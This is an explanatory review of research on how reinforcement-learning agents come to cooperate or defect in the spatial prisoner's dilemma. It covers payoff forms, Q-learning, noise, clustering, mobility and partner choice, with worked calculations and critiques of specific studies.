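# How reinforcement-learning agents come to cooperate in the spatial prisoner's dilemma

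## The game, the lattice and the learning rule

In the spatial prisoner's dilemma, self-interested agents each occupy a site on a grid and repeatedly play the same two-player game with their neighbours. In any single round, defecting gives an agent at least as high a payoff as cooperating, but every agent gets a higher payoff when all cooperate than when all defect. Biologists, economists and physicists have used the model since the early 1990s to study how cooperation can last when selfishness is rewarded.

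In most of that work, agents followed a fixed rule of copying a neighbour who was doing well. Newer work replaces copying with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that brought more reward. Each agent is usually an independent learner, meaning that it learns only from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of its environment. With the simplest design, most such agents learn to defect. Many studies nonetheless report cooperation under particular conditions, and they disagree about whether it comes from clusters of cooperators, learned reciprocity, noise, differences between the learners, or rewards that depend on reputation and on how the neighbours fare.

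Some of these studies have only two agents, who meet every round. Others use a well-mixed population, in which any agent may meet any other, and the rest place the agents on a grid. A mechanism that works for a pair may fail on a grid, where an agent faces several partners at once.

### Two forms of the prisoner's dilemma

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R, and if both defect, each earns the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation payoff T and the cooperator earns the "sucker's payoff" S. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, 2002) states the two usual conditions, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Under the first, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player chooses. Under the second, two players earn more by cooperating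 steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

Lattice studies usually shrink the four payoffs to one adjustable number, b, and they do it in two ways.

| Payoff | Weak form | Strict form |
|---|---|---|
| R (both cooperate) | 1 | 1 |
| T (defect against a cooperator) | b, with b between 1 and 2 | 1 + b, with b between 0 and 1 |
| S (cooperate against a defector) | 0 | −b |
| P (both defect) | 0 | 0 |

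The letter b means different things in the two columns. In the weak form it is the whole temptation payoff, while in the strict form it is only the extra that a defector gains, and also the loss of a cooperator who meets a defector. A weak game with b = 1.1 and a strict game with b = 0.1 therefore have the same temptation payoff, 1.1, and differ only in S. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) uses the weak form, and *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict one.

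In the strict form, a cooperator gives up b so that the other player gains 1 + b, whatever the other player does. In the weak form, a cooperator gives up b − 1 against another cooperator and nothing against a defector, so an agent surrounded by defectors has no immediate reason to prefer either action. For an agent with four neighbours, the average payoff per game is as follows.

| Cooperating neighbours | Strict, b = 0.1: cooperate | Strict, b = 0.1: defect | Weak, b = 1.1: cooperate | Weak, b = 1.1: defect |
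|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.825 | 0.750 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 1.000 | 1.100 |

In the strict game, defection's advantage is 0.1 in every row. In the weak game, it shrinks from 0.1 to zero as neighbours switch to defection, which is when a cooperator most needs help. Cooperation levels in a weak game therefore do not predict how much the same agents would cooperate in a strict one.

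### The lattice and the order of moves

In the standard set-up, the agents fill a square lattice whose edges wrap around, so an agent on the right-hand border has a neighbour on the left-hand border and every agent has four neighbours. Each agent plays those directly above, below, left and right of it. It picks one action per round and uses it against all four, so it cannot cooperate with one neighbour while defecting against another. Ku and colleagues use the average of the four payoffs as the reward, while Mangold and colleagues use the sum.

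Ku and colleagues use simultaneous updating, in which all agents choose their actions based on the previous round, play their games, and then update together. Mangold and colleagues instead draw one agent at random and let it act, collect its payoff and learn before drawing the next. On their lattice of 100 by 100 sites, one step consists of 10,000 such draws. Each agent therefore acts once per step on average, but roughly 37 per cent of agents are not drawn in any given step.

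Studies usually report their results as the cooperation level, which is the fraction of agents cooperating, averaged over the last part of a run. Ku and colleagues run 2,500 agents for two million rounds and average over the last 10,000. Mangold and colleagues run the simplest version of their model for 20,000 steps and average over the last 2,000.

### Imitation, the older rule

Before researchers studied learning agents on the lattice, they studied agents that imitate their neighbours. In the simplest version, each agent compares its own payoff with its neighbours' and adopts the action of whoever earned most. Nowak and May (1992) used this rule in weak games and found that cooperators survive indefinitely in clusters. The payoffs at the border of a cluster protect them. With four neighbours and a straight border, a cooperator on the edge touches three other cooperators and earns 3, while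 the defector facing it touches only one cooperator and earns b, which is less than 2, so the defector copies the cooperator. Researchers call this protection spatial reciprocity.

Cooperation can collapse when agents update one at a time instead of simultaneously. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, starting with a single defector at the centre of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators. With simultaneous updating, cooperators and defectors still coexisted after 217 generations, in an intricate symmetrical pattern. When at most one agent updated at a time, the whole grid was defecting within about a hundred generations. However, this collapse occurred in a harsh setting. In a textbook chapter, *Robustness and fragility*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) confirm that one-at-a-time updating destroys cooperation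 when T is 1.85. When they lower T to 1.3, more than half of the agents cooperate in the long run, even with one-at-a-time updating, random errors and a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection.

A second version of imitation makes copying a matter of probability. An agent picks one neighbour at random and copies it with probability W, given by the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula of the same shape in physics:

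W = 1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / K])

If the two payoffs are equal, W is one half. The smaller K is, the more the payoff difference affects W. When the neighbour earned 0.5 more, the agent copies it with probability 0.73 if K is 0.5 and 0.99 if K is 0.1. The agent may also copy a neighbour who earned 0.5 less, with probability 0.27 if K is 0.5 and under 0.01 if K is 0.1.

Some of these errors help cooperators. In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005) varied K on the four-neighbour lattice and found that cooperators withstand the greatest temptation when K is about 0.32. With K near zero or very large, they die out as soon as b rises above 1. Even at the best K, cooperators on this lattice survive only up to b = 1.078, according to *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial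 social dilemmas* (Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó, 2009).

Older papers report far higher limits, largely because their agents also play against themselves, which gives every cooperator an extra payoff of 1. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, include self-play and find that cooperators survive up to b = 1.847 when K is 0.1. The learning studies omit self-play and often set b well above 1.078, so their results should be compared with a population of Fermi imitators in which no cooperators survive.

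### Q-learning

Imitation requires an agent to know what its neighbours earned. Q-learning requires only its own rewards. The agent keeps a table with one row for each situation, or state, that it can tell apart and one column for each action. Each entry, a Q-value, is its current estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action in that state. After acting, the agent revises the one entry it has just used:

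new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took and r is the reward it received. The new state is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the larger of the two entries in that state's row, which is the highest return the agent currently expects from that state onward. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. Ku and colleagues use 0.1, which keeps nine-tenths of the old estimate, while Mangold and colleagues use 0.75, which keeps a quarter.

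The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 every round forever has a total discounted value of 10. With γ = 0, only the current round's reward counts.

The agent usually chooses its action by the ε-greedy rule. With probability ε it picks one of the two actions at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the higher entry in the current row. Half of the random picks coincide with the preferred action, so the agent takes the action with the lower entry with probability ε/2. Every reported cooperation level therefore has a minimum of ε/2, the share of agents that still cooperate when all of them prefer defection in every state. This share is 0.5 per cent at ε = 0.01 and 7.5 per cent at ε = 0.15.

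Q-learning is the most common learning rule in this field. Others include the older Bush–Mosteller model, SARSA (a close relative of Q-learning), and deep learning versions that replace the table with a neural network.

### What the agent can see

The update rule leaves open what counts as a state. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, treat this choice as central because the state holds everything an agent can take into account when it acts. Early studies mostly used a self-regarding state, in which an agent considers only its own last action, so the table has four entries.

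| State: own last action | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Q(C, C) | Q(C, D) |
| Defected | Q(D, C) | Q(D, D) |

An agent with this table can learn to repeat its last action or to alternate, but not to cooperate when its neighbours do, because the table doesn't record what they did. Mangold and colleagues attribute the very low cooperation among plain learners on a full lattice to this missing information, since agents who know nothing of their surroundings cannot form protective clusters.

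In the neighbour-counting state, the agent bases its choice on how many of its neighbours cooperated last round. With four neighbours, this gives a table of five rows and ten entries. Ku and colleagues and *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) both use this design.

| State: neighbours who cooperated last round | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Q(0, C) | Q(0, D) |
| 1 | Q(1, C) | Q(1, D) |
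| 2 | Q(2, C) | Q(2, D) |
| 3 | Q(3, C) | Q(3, D) |
| 4 | Q(4, C) | Q(4, D) |

This table can represent conditional cooperation, that is, cooperating more when others have cooperated. For example, an agent might defect in rows 0 to 2 and cooperate in rows 3 and 4. The count does not identify which neighbours cooperated, so an agent can respond to the overall level of cooperation around it but not to a particular neighbour.

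*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), a lattice study of a game in which players contribute to a shared pot, uses a coarser design with three states: more cooperators than defectors nearby, more defectors than cooperators, or equal numbers. Studies of pairs often record both players' last actions, which gives four states. An agent in such a pair always knows exactly who did what, but an agent on the lattice does not under either of the two tables above.

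### One update, worked through

Take a neighbour-counting agent in the strict game with b = 0.1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. One of its four neighbours cooperated last round, so it is in row 1. Its entry for defecting there is 0.50, and it defects. This round two of the four neighbours cooperate. The agent earns 1.1 from each of those two and nothing from the others, an average of 0.55. It moves to row 2, where the better entry is 0.60. The entry for defecting in row 1 becomes

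0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.55 + 0.9 × 0.60) = 0.450 + 0.109 = 0.559

Had the agent cooperated, it would have earned 1 from each of the two cooperators and lost 0.1 to each of the two defectors, for an average of 0.45. It would still have moved to row 2, because its neighbours chose at the same moment and could not react to its choice. If its entry for cooperating had also been 0.50, that entry would now be 0.549.

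The difference is only 0.01, but it favours defection, as it would for any number of cooperating neighbours. Cooperation can end up with the higher Q-value in two ways. Rounds in which the agent cooperates may be followed by better ones, which requires neighbours who respond to its earlier actions, or the agent's estimates may be wrong in cooperation's favour. Much of the dispute over learned reciprocity and noise is about which of these is happening.

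### Four things called noise

Random exploration, the ε in the choice rule, changes what an agent does, and the agent learns from the outcome as it does from any other.

Payoff noise disturbs the reward rather than the choice of action. Zheng and colleagues describe learning models that add random draws to the payoffs, from either a normal distribution or a Lévy distribution, which occasionally produces an enormous value. In the imitation model in *Noise induced enhancement of network reciprocity in social dilemmas* (2013), each agent similarly misjudges its payoff by a random percentage before comparing itself with a neighbour.

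Learning noise arises without any outside disturbance, because agents update on small samples, here one round at a time. The agent in the worked example might have met four cooperators and earned 1.1, or met none and earned 0. The updated entry would differ by 0.11 between these two cases, before counting any difference in the value of the next state. This is eleven times the 0.01 by which defection gained on cooperation. A higher learning rate makes these swings larger. At α = 0.75, the latest round makes up three-quarters of the estimate, and a single lucky or unlucky encounter can reverse an agent's preference.

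The K of the Fermi rule represents errors in copying, so it applies only to imitators; a Q-learner copies nobody. In practice, papers don't always separate copying errors from other kinds of noise. Szolnoki and colleagues use a single K to represent fluctuating payoffs, mistaken decisions and individual willingness to take risks. Izquierdo and colleagues use "noise" for the chance that an agent picks a strategy at random, which is much closer to exploration. A Fermi imitator can only adopt an action that some neighbour already uses, so cooperation cannot return once it has vanished from the grid, whereas an exploring agent keeps reintroducing it. We therefore can't infer the best exploration rate for learners from the finding that a K of 0.32 serves cooperators best.

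### Why the usual guarantee fails

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that a single agent's Q-values converge to the optimal values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The average reward and the chances of reaching each next state must depend only on the present state and action. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Its learning rates must also shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

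Exploration meets the condition on repeated trials, at least for states that keep occurring. Most lattice studies use a constant learning rate, which violates the condition that rates shrink, so some fluctuation would remain even for an agent learning alone. The more serious failure is that the rewards change as the neighbours learn. Suppose an agent's neighbours cooperate half the time. Defecting then earns it 0.55 per round on average in the strict game with b = 0.1. If the neighbours later learn to defect and cooperate only through exploration at ε = 0.01, defecting earns about 0.0055, even though the agent's state and action may be the same as before. Each agent is adjusting to neighbours who are themselves adjusting, which is known as non-stationarity.

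Outdated estimates can also persist. An agent that explores at ε = 0.01 tries its less favoured action about once in 200 rounds. With α = 0.1, the agent needs seven trials to halve the weight of an old estimate, which takes about 1,400 rounds even if it stays in a single state. Its neighbours may have changed their behaviour many times by then.

The single-agent convergence theorem does not cover multi-agent learning, although Mangold and colleagues write that sufficient exploration also ensures that their multi-agent algorithm converges. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that simultaneous learning invalidates the assumption behind the single-agent proofs, and that independent learners may fail to converge, although they often perform acceptably in practice. How often they fail depends on the game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*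 (2026) cites experiments on a grid game in which independent Q-learners converged in 20 per cent of trials, while a method that takes the other players' rewards into account converged in all of them.

Learners can still settle without the guarantee. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) proves a stability theorem for ε-greedy Q-learners. If every agent's Q-values are correct given what the others do, and every agent has a single best action in each state, the learning dynamics return to that arrangement after a small disturbance. The proof shows that as long as no Q-value strays by more than half of the smallest gap between the best and second-best Q-values, no agent's preferred action changes, and each agent again faces a steady environment.

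Learning noise can produce larger disturbances than that. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied two agents with constant learning and exploration rates. They found that the agents keep moving from one pair of strategies to another, and leave more readily when the gap between Q-values is small. They therefore measure the share of time the agents spend cooperating rather than where they end up. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) also studies two agents, but with a smoother choice rule than ε-greedy. These agents may begin to oscillate only after millions of steps, longer than either of the lattice runs described above.

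## Whether clustering helps learners as it helps imitators

The oldest explanation of cooperation on a grid is spatial reciprocity, the protection that clusters gave Nowak and May's imitators. This protection depends on how imitators use payoffs. An imitator at the edge of a cluster compares its own payoff with its neighbours' payoffs, which favours cooperation, whereas a learner in the same position compares what it earns by cooperating with what it earns by defecting, which favours defection. Some papers on learning agents nevertheless attribute the cooperation they find to spatial reciprocity.

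### The edge of a cluster

Suppose cooperators fill one half of a lattice and defectors fill the other, with a flat border between them. They play the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.4, and each agent's payoff is the sum of what it earns against its four neighbours.

| Agent's position | Payoff now | Highest payoff among its neighbours | Payoff if it alone switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the cluster | 4 | 4 (a cooperator) | 5.6 |
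| Cooperator on the border | 3 | 4 (a cooperator) | 4.2 |
| Defector on the border | 1.4 | 3 (a cooperator) | 1 |
| Defector one row further out | 0 | 1.4 (a defector) | 0 |

An agent that copies its best-earning neighbour uses the third column, so the border defector becomes a cooperator and the cluster grows by a row. A learner uses the fourth column. The border cooperator earns 3 but would earn 3b, or 4.2, by defecting, so it learns to defect. The border defector would drop from 1.4 to 1 by cooperating, so it keeps defecting. The same holds for any b above 1, because defecting earns b times as much as cooperating in both positions.

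The cooperators deepest inside the cluster would gain the most from defecting, 1.6 per round compared with 1.2 on the border. Imitators surrounded by cooperators keep cooperating because they have no defector to copy, but a learner can discover the gain by exploring. At ε = 0.02, it tries its less favoured action about once in a hundred turns, and a cooperator in the middle of a cluster earns 5.6 instead of 4 when it defects.

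A longer time horizon does not change the answer as long as the neighbours do not respond to what the agent does. For example, suppose a border agent with a self-regarding state has three neighbours who always cooperate and one who always defects. If γ is 0.8, defecting every round is worth 4.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 21, while cooperating once and defecting from then on is worth 3 + 0.8 × 21 = 19.8. The difference of 1.2 equals the immediate difference in payoff. It is the same for any γ because the agent's current action does not affect the value of later rounds.

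In the strict game the cluster fares no better, since defection's advantage there is the same whatever the neighbours do.

### Plain learners on full and half-empty grids

Mangold and colleagues simulated the case this calculation describes. Their agents have a self-regarding state and start with random roles and all Q-values at zero. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, very few agents cooperate on a full lattice, which matches earlier studies of the same kind of learner.

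Mangold and colleagues found that cooperation survived at every temptation they tried, whereas it dies out among Fermi imitators under similar conditions. They attribute this to players learning that nobody earns anything if everyone defects. That seems unlikely, since a self-regarding agent does not observe what others do and cannot make them cooperate by cooperating itself. Cooperation may instead persist because exploration alone keeps 1 per cent of agents cooperating at ε = 0.02, and because in the weak game both actions give an agent with four defecting neighbours the same payoff.

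Mangold and colleagues also tested lattices with agents on only a randomly chosen share of the sites. Cooperation rose steadily as this share, the density, fell, and at low densities it hardly depended on b. Mangold and colleagues attribute this to isolated agents rather than to empty sites sheltering cooperators. At a density of 0.1, many agents have no neighbours and earn nothing whatever they do, so in effect they cooperate or defect with equal probability each round.

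The size of this effect depends on the density of agents. Each of the four sites next to an agent is empty with probability one minus the density, so at density 0.1 about 66 per cent of agents (0.9 to the fourth power) have no neighbours. If half of them cooperate, they contribute about 33 percentage points to the cooperation level.

| Density | Agents with no neighbour | Agents with exactly one | Cooperation level due to coin-flipping alone |
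|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 29% | 33 points |
| 0.3 | 24% | 41% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 6% | 25% | 3 points |
| 0.59 | 3% | 16% | 1 point |

At density 0.1, a third of the population counts as cooperating with no one to cooperate with. Most of the agents with one neighbour are in isolated pairs, which hold about 21 per cent of the population. If one agent in a pair defects, the other earns zero from either action, much like an agent with no neighbours. Cooperation is high on a sparse grid mostly because few agents are playing, so the high level is not evidence that holes protect clusters.

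At density 0.5, coin-flipping is not enough of an explanation, because it accounts for only three percentage points. Mangold and colleagues say that isolation still plays a smaller part there. A plausible further reason is that agents with one or two neighbours more often have no cooperating neighbour, and so more often face the tie between actions. Comparing agents with different numbers of neighbours would test this.

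Movement did not help these agents form clusters either. Mangold and colleagues added a third action, an attempt to move to a random empty neighboring site, which succeeds with a fixed probability called the mobility rate. If the move succeeds, the agent plays from its new site; if it fails, the agent sits out that turn. At b = 1.4, cooperation stayed within a narrow range at every density and mobility rate. It was lowest when the lattice was almost full or when moves almost never succeeded. In both cases, an agent that tries to leave usually stays where it is.

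### When learners are allowed to copy

Clusters did appear once Mangold and colleagues removed the actions "cooperate" and "defect". Agents then chose between moving and "copy the best", which means adopting the role of the neighbour with the highest payoff. They still used Q-learning, but to learn when to imitate.

With this change, agents on the border again switch strategy as imitators do, by comparing their neighbours' earnings. A border cooperator can no longer try defecting to see what it earns. It can become a defector only by copying one, and on a flat border the best-earning neighbour is a cooperator. Exploration cannot bring cooperation back once it has vanished, even though ε is 0.15 in these runs, because a random choice between copying and moving never turns an agent into a cooperator when there are none nearby.

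Across 20 runs of 100,000 steps at b = 1.4, Mangold and colleagues found complete defection at almost all densities and mobility rates. The exception was a peak in cooperation near density 0.59 when agents rarely moved. This density is the square lattice's percolation threshold, about 0.593, above which enough separate islands of occupied sites join to form one connected group that spans the grid.

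Mangold and colleagues attribute the peak to slow agents gathering in clusters that defectors cannot break into. This may happen near the threshold because cooperators need enough neighbours to support one another, but an empty site next to a cluster also holds no defector to exploit it. In their snapshots at the threshold density, defectors take over by step 110 when every attempted move succeeds, but clusters of cooperators remain at step 100,000 when only one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

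The snapshots also show that agents that choose to copy are mostly cooperators in clusters, while those that choose to move are mostly defectors. A defector that moves next to three cooperators earns 4.2 at b = 1.4, more than any cooperator can earn, so the cooperators beside it copy it and the cluster breaks up. This happens more often the faster the defectors move. Compared with a lattice where no agent can move, even a little mobility raises cooperation near the threshold and lowers it at smaller densities.

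Adding a "persist" action, which lets an agent keep both its role and its place for that turn, made cooperation more common. The peaks in cooperation grew taller, and cooperators appeared just below the percolation threshold, where agents without this action had all defected. Mangold and colleagues describe the result as a symbiosis in which persisting cooperators surround copying ones. The copiers then have fewer defectors among the neighbours they compare, and the persisting agents earn more than they would alone or next to defectors.

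The evidence that persisting matters is good, because the runs with and without the action differ in little else. The evidence for shielding is weaker, because it consists of snapshots and a correlation between agents' roles and their actions, and a simpler process would produce both. A cooperator that persists cannot become a defector on that turn, wherever it stands, so a cluster with many persisting members will break up more slowly even if they shield nobody. Scattering the same number of persisting agents at random through a cluster would distinguish the two explanations.

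Little of this depends on learning. Mangold and colleagues point out that a curve of much the same shape came from an older model, in which agents copied their best neighbour by a fixed rule and moved at random. They take the agreement as a check on their simulations. It also suggests that clusters returned because the agents could compare payoffs, a claim others have tested directly.

### Comparing payoffs with neighbours

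Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran the same game on several kinds of network and varied the rule agents used to change their behaviour. Their populations included a lattice of 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each, random networks, networks with a few highly connected hubs, and two real networks of email and encryption users. For a well-mixed population, they used a random network rewired after every round. Each agent had a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed action. The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0 and T = 1.5, with S either −0.5 or 0.

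Structure strongly affected most imitators. When agents copied their best-earning neighbour, cooperation survived on every fixed network but not in the well-mixed population. Fermi imitators cooperated on the lattice when S was 0 but not when it was −0.5. Only imitators that copied a random neighbour, regardless of payoff, were unaffected by structure. Spatial reciprocity therefore requires agents to copy those who earn more.

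Network structure made no clear difference to agents that ignored their neighbours' payoffs. Some of these agents used best response, a rule close to the learner's side of the border calculation. Each agent works out what cooperating and defecting would have earned against its neighbours' last actions, then slightly raises its probability of choosing the better action. With S = −0.5, all of these agents ended up defecting on every network. With S = 0, some cooperation lingered and slowly declined, which Cimini and Sánchez attribute to the two actions earning the same against a defector.

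They also tested reinforcement learners that follow the Bush–Mosteller model rather than Q-learning. Each agent has an aspiration, a payoff that it treats as good enough. It becomes more likely to repeat an action that earns more than the aspiration and less likely to repeat one that earns less. With an aspiration halfway between P and R, between 30 and 40 per cent of these agents cooperated, and the level did not depend on the network.

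The payoffs explain how cooperation can last here without clusters. If a fraction x of an agent's neighbours cooperate, defecting earns it 1.5x per neighbour, which is less than an aspiration of 0.5 when fewer than a third cooperate. Once cooperation falls that low, defectors become dissatisfied and cooperate more often. When Cimini and Sánchez raised the aspiration above R, so that even mutual cooperation fell short of it, cooperation settled near one half, again on every network.

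They conclude that space helps only agents who compare payoffs with their neighbours. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, found an exception with the same family of learners. They placed 100 agents on a ring and compared fixed positions with positions shuffled after each round. Shuffling tests clustering cleanly because it keeps the number of neighbours the same and removes only the chance of meeting the same ones again. In their game, a cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff for each neighbour, and that neighbour gains either 2 or 6.

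With two neighbours and a benefit of 6, agents in fixed positions cooperated more than shuffled ones, and cooperators tended to stand next to cooperators. With a benefit of 2, the difference was small. It also shrank as the number of neighbours grew. The aspiration, which was 1 in the main runs, makes sense of this pattern:

| Benefit and neighbours | Cooperator's average payoff with one cooperating neighbour | With two | With all |
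|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 6, two neighbours | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Benefit 2, two neighbours | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit 6, six neighbours | 0 | 1 | 5 |

In the top row, one cooperating neighbour is enough to lift a cooperator above its aspiration, so two adjacent cooperators can sustain each other's cooperation. In the middle row, even a cooperator surrounded by cooperators only just reaches 1. In the bottom row, a cooperator needs three cooperating neighbours out of six to be satisfied. Defecting would always give these agents a higher payoff, but they don't compare the two actions. They stay with any action whose payoff meets their aspiration, and cooperating within a cluster can do so.

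The papers disagree less than they seem to. With S = −0.5 and T = 1.5, the agents of Cimini and Sánchez give up 0.5 to provide 1.5, a ratio of 3, and they have ten neighbours. Ezaki and Masuda would expect no help from structure under those conditions. But Cimini and Sánchez also report that cooperation is independent of structure throughout a range of payoffs that includes a few much milder dilemmas. The measurements differ too, because Ezaki and Masuda start their agents with an 80 per cent chance of cooperating and average over the first 25 rounds, to match laboratory experiments with people. Structure may therefore slow the decline of cooperation without sustaining it indefinitely.

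The clearest contrast between Q-learners and imitators comes from networks with hubs. Cimini and Sánchez explain that hubs help imitators cooperate because a hub plays more games, so it usually earns more than its neighbours, and they copy it. If it cooperates, a group of cooperators forms around it. Ku and colleagues put neighbour-counting Q-learners on such networks and found the reverse of the usual pattern, with hubs hardly cooperating and agents with few neighbours cooperating the most. They regard the protection that clusters give cooperators as a result about imitators. Their agents have no reason to follow a hub, since they never see what it earns.

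The number of neighbours also seems to affect learners and imitators differently, although the findings for learners conflict. Cooperation is highest with about three neighbours on Ku and colleagues' lattice. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) models agents that also choose between intuition and deliberation, and finds that additional connections favour cooperation, the opposite of what imitation models usually predict.

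### Learners that choose their partners

In the models so far, each agent must play all its neighbours. If agents could refuse to play defectors, cooperators in a cluster might be able to protect themselves even if no agent copied another. Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 900 agents playing the weak prisoner's dilemma on a four-neighbour lattice.

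Each agent uses one small neural network to choose between cooperating and defecting, and another to choose which of its four neighbours to play. Both networks estimate Q-values. A game takes place only if two neighbours choose each other, and an agent still uses the same action against everyone it plays. By default, the networks receive the actions of the agent and its neighbours over the last four rounds. Ren and Zeng trained the agents for 60,000 steps and repeated each experiment five times.

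The agents cooperated almost completely up to b = 1.2, but the level then fell quickly, from 0.987 at b = 1.20 to 0.294 at b = 1.26. For comparison, Ren and Zeng simulated Fermi imitators with K = 0.1 that also took past payoffs into account, and only 54 per cent of them cooperated at b = 1.1.

Cooperation fell over the first 3,000 training steps, leaving small clusters of cooperators, which then expanded. In the first ten episodes, of ten steps each, neighbouring cooperators agreed to play each other 77 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for neighbouring defectors. Later, cooperators at the edge of a cluster tended to avoid the defectors beside them.

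This selectivity is a little odd given the payoffs of the weak game. A cooperator gains nothing immediate by refusing a defector, since it earns zero whether it plays or refuses. An agent can learn from its own payoffs to accept cooperators, because by refusing one it gives up 1 if it cooperates and b if it defects, but it has no immediate reason to accept or refuse defectors. A defector loses b every time a cooperator refuses it. In the strict game, refusing a defector would also spare the cooperator a loss, so partner choice might be easier to learn there.

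A larger difficulty is that these agents do not learn from their payoffs alone. Ren and Zeng wanted to bring the logic of the Fermi rule into reinforcement learning, so they trained the networks on a reward that includes a comparison with the rest of the population:

reward = [(n + 1) × own payoff − m × average payoff of agents taking the other action] / 5

Here n is the number of neighbours taking the same action as the agent, and m is the number taking the other action. The average covers the whole population, so during training each agent receives information that an independent learner would not have.

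The formula changes which action is better. In the table below, b is 1.2, all four games take place, and payoffs do not change from round to round. For the population averages, I use the payoffs Ren and Zeng report for trained agents, 3.52 for cooperators and 1.41 for defectors.

| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff: cooperate | Payoff: defect | Training reward: cooperate | Training reward: defect |
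|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.13 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.45 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.12 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.00 | −1.86 |

The cooperator on a flat border has three cooperating neighbours. Its payoff would rise from 3 to 3.6 if it defected, but its training reward would fall from 2.12 to −0.67. The agent earns more reward by cooperating when at least two neighbours cooperate, and by defecting when fewer do. A reward like this holds clusters together even if agents cannot refuse to play.

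An experiment in the paper's appendix bears this out. Ren and Zeng removed partner choice and kept the modified reward:

| Cooperation level | b = 1.0 | b = 1.1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified reward and partner choice | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Modified reward only | 1 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

At b = 1.1, partner choice adds almost nothing, and the reward alone accounts for the advantage over imitators. At b = 1.2, partner choice raises cooperation from 0.18 to 0.98. This is the best evidence that learned refusal can protect a cluster, but the agents' reward already favours clusters. A run with partner choice and ordinary payoffs would show whether refusal is enough on its own. Not every comparison between an agent and its group works this well. Ren and Zeng also tried two other published methods of modifying rewards, and neither got more than 24 per cent of agents to cooperate at b = 1.1.

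Agents become less selective about whom they play as temptation (b) grows. At b = 1.20, neighbours were willing to play a cooperator 90 per cent of the time and a defector 55 per cent of the time, according to Ren and Zeng. At b = 1.26, the figures were 85 and 80 per cent, so agents hardly distinguished between the two, and most of them defected. It isn't clear whether weak selectivity caused the defection or resulted from it, since an agent whose neighbours nearly all defect gets little practice at telling cooperators from defectors.

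Cooperation also depended on memory. Agents that remembered only the latest round had a cooperation level of 0.64 when b was 1.20 and 0.19 when b was 1.22, whereas agents that remembered four rounds kept cooperation high at both values. Ren and Zeng infer that longer experience helps agents recognise defectors. But the setting they varied also controls how much past payoffs count towards the current reward, so agents with longer memory had a smoother reward as well as more information, and either could have helped.

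### Interacting and learning in the same place

The most direct study of whether clustering helps learners as it helps imitators is Wang, Shi and Zhou's (2025) *Spatial reciprocity under reinforcement learning mechanism*. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, it found that spatial reciprocity appears among reinforcement learners only when the neighbourhoods in which they play and learn overlap. Living next to cooperators would then not be enough unless agents also learned locally.

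A strictly independent learner learns only from its own rewards, so the term "learning neighbourhood" has no obvious meaning for it. Zheng and colleagues do not specify whether the term refers to the neighbours whose actions the agent observes or those whose results influence its updates. If it means neighbours' results, the finding agrees with what happened when Mangold's agents could copy and when Ren and Zeng's agents received a reward based on comparison. If it means neighbours' actions, the finding would be more surprising, because observing a neighbour's action does not by itself change the border calculation.

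Studies of imitation have addressed a version of the same question, with conflicting results. *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) separates the neighbours an agent plays from the agents it can copy, and reports that a difference between the two groups can increase cooperation. It also cites an earlier lattice study in which cooperation collapsed when the two neighbourhoods differed even slightly in size. Wang, Shi and Zhou's condition may therefore depend on the details of their model, and it should be tested with other learning rules.

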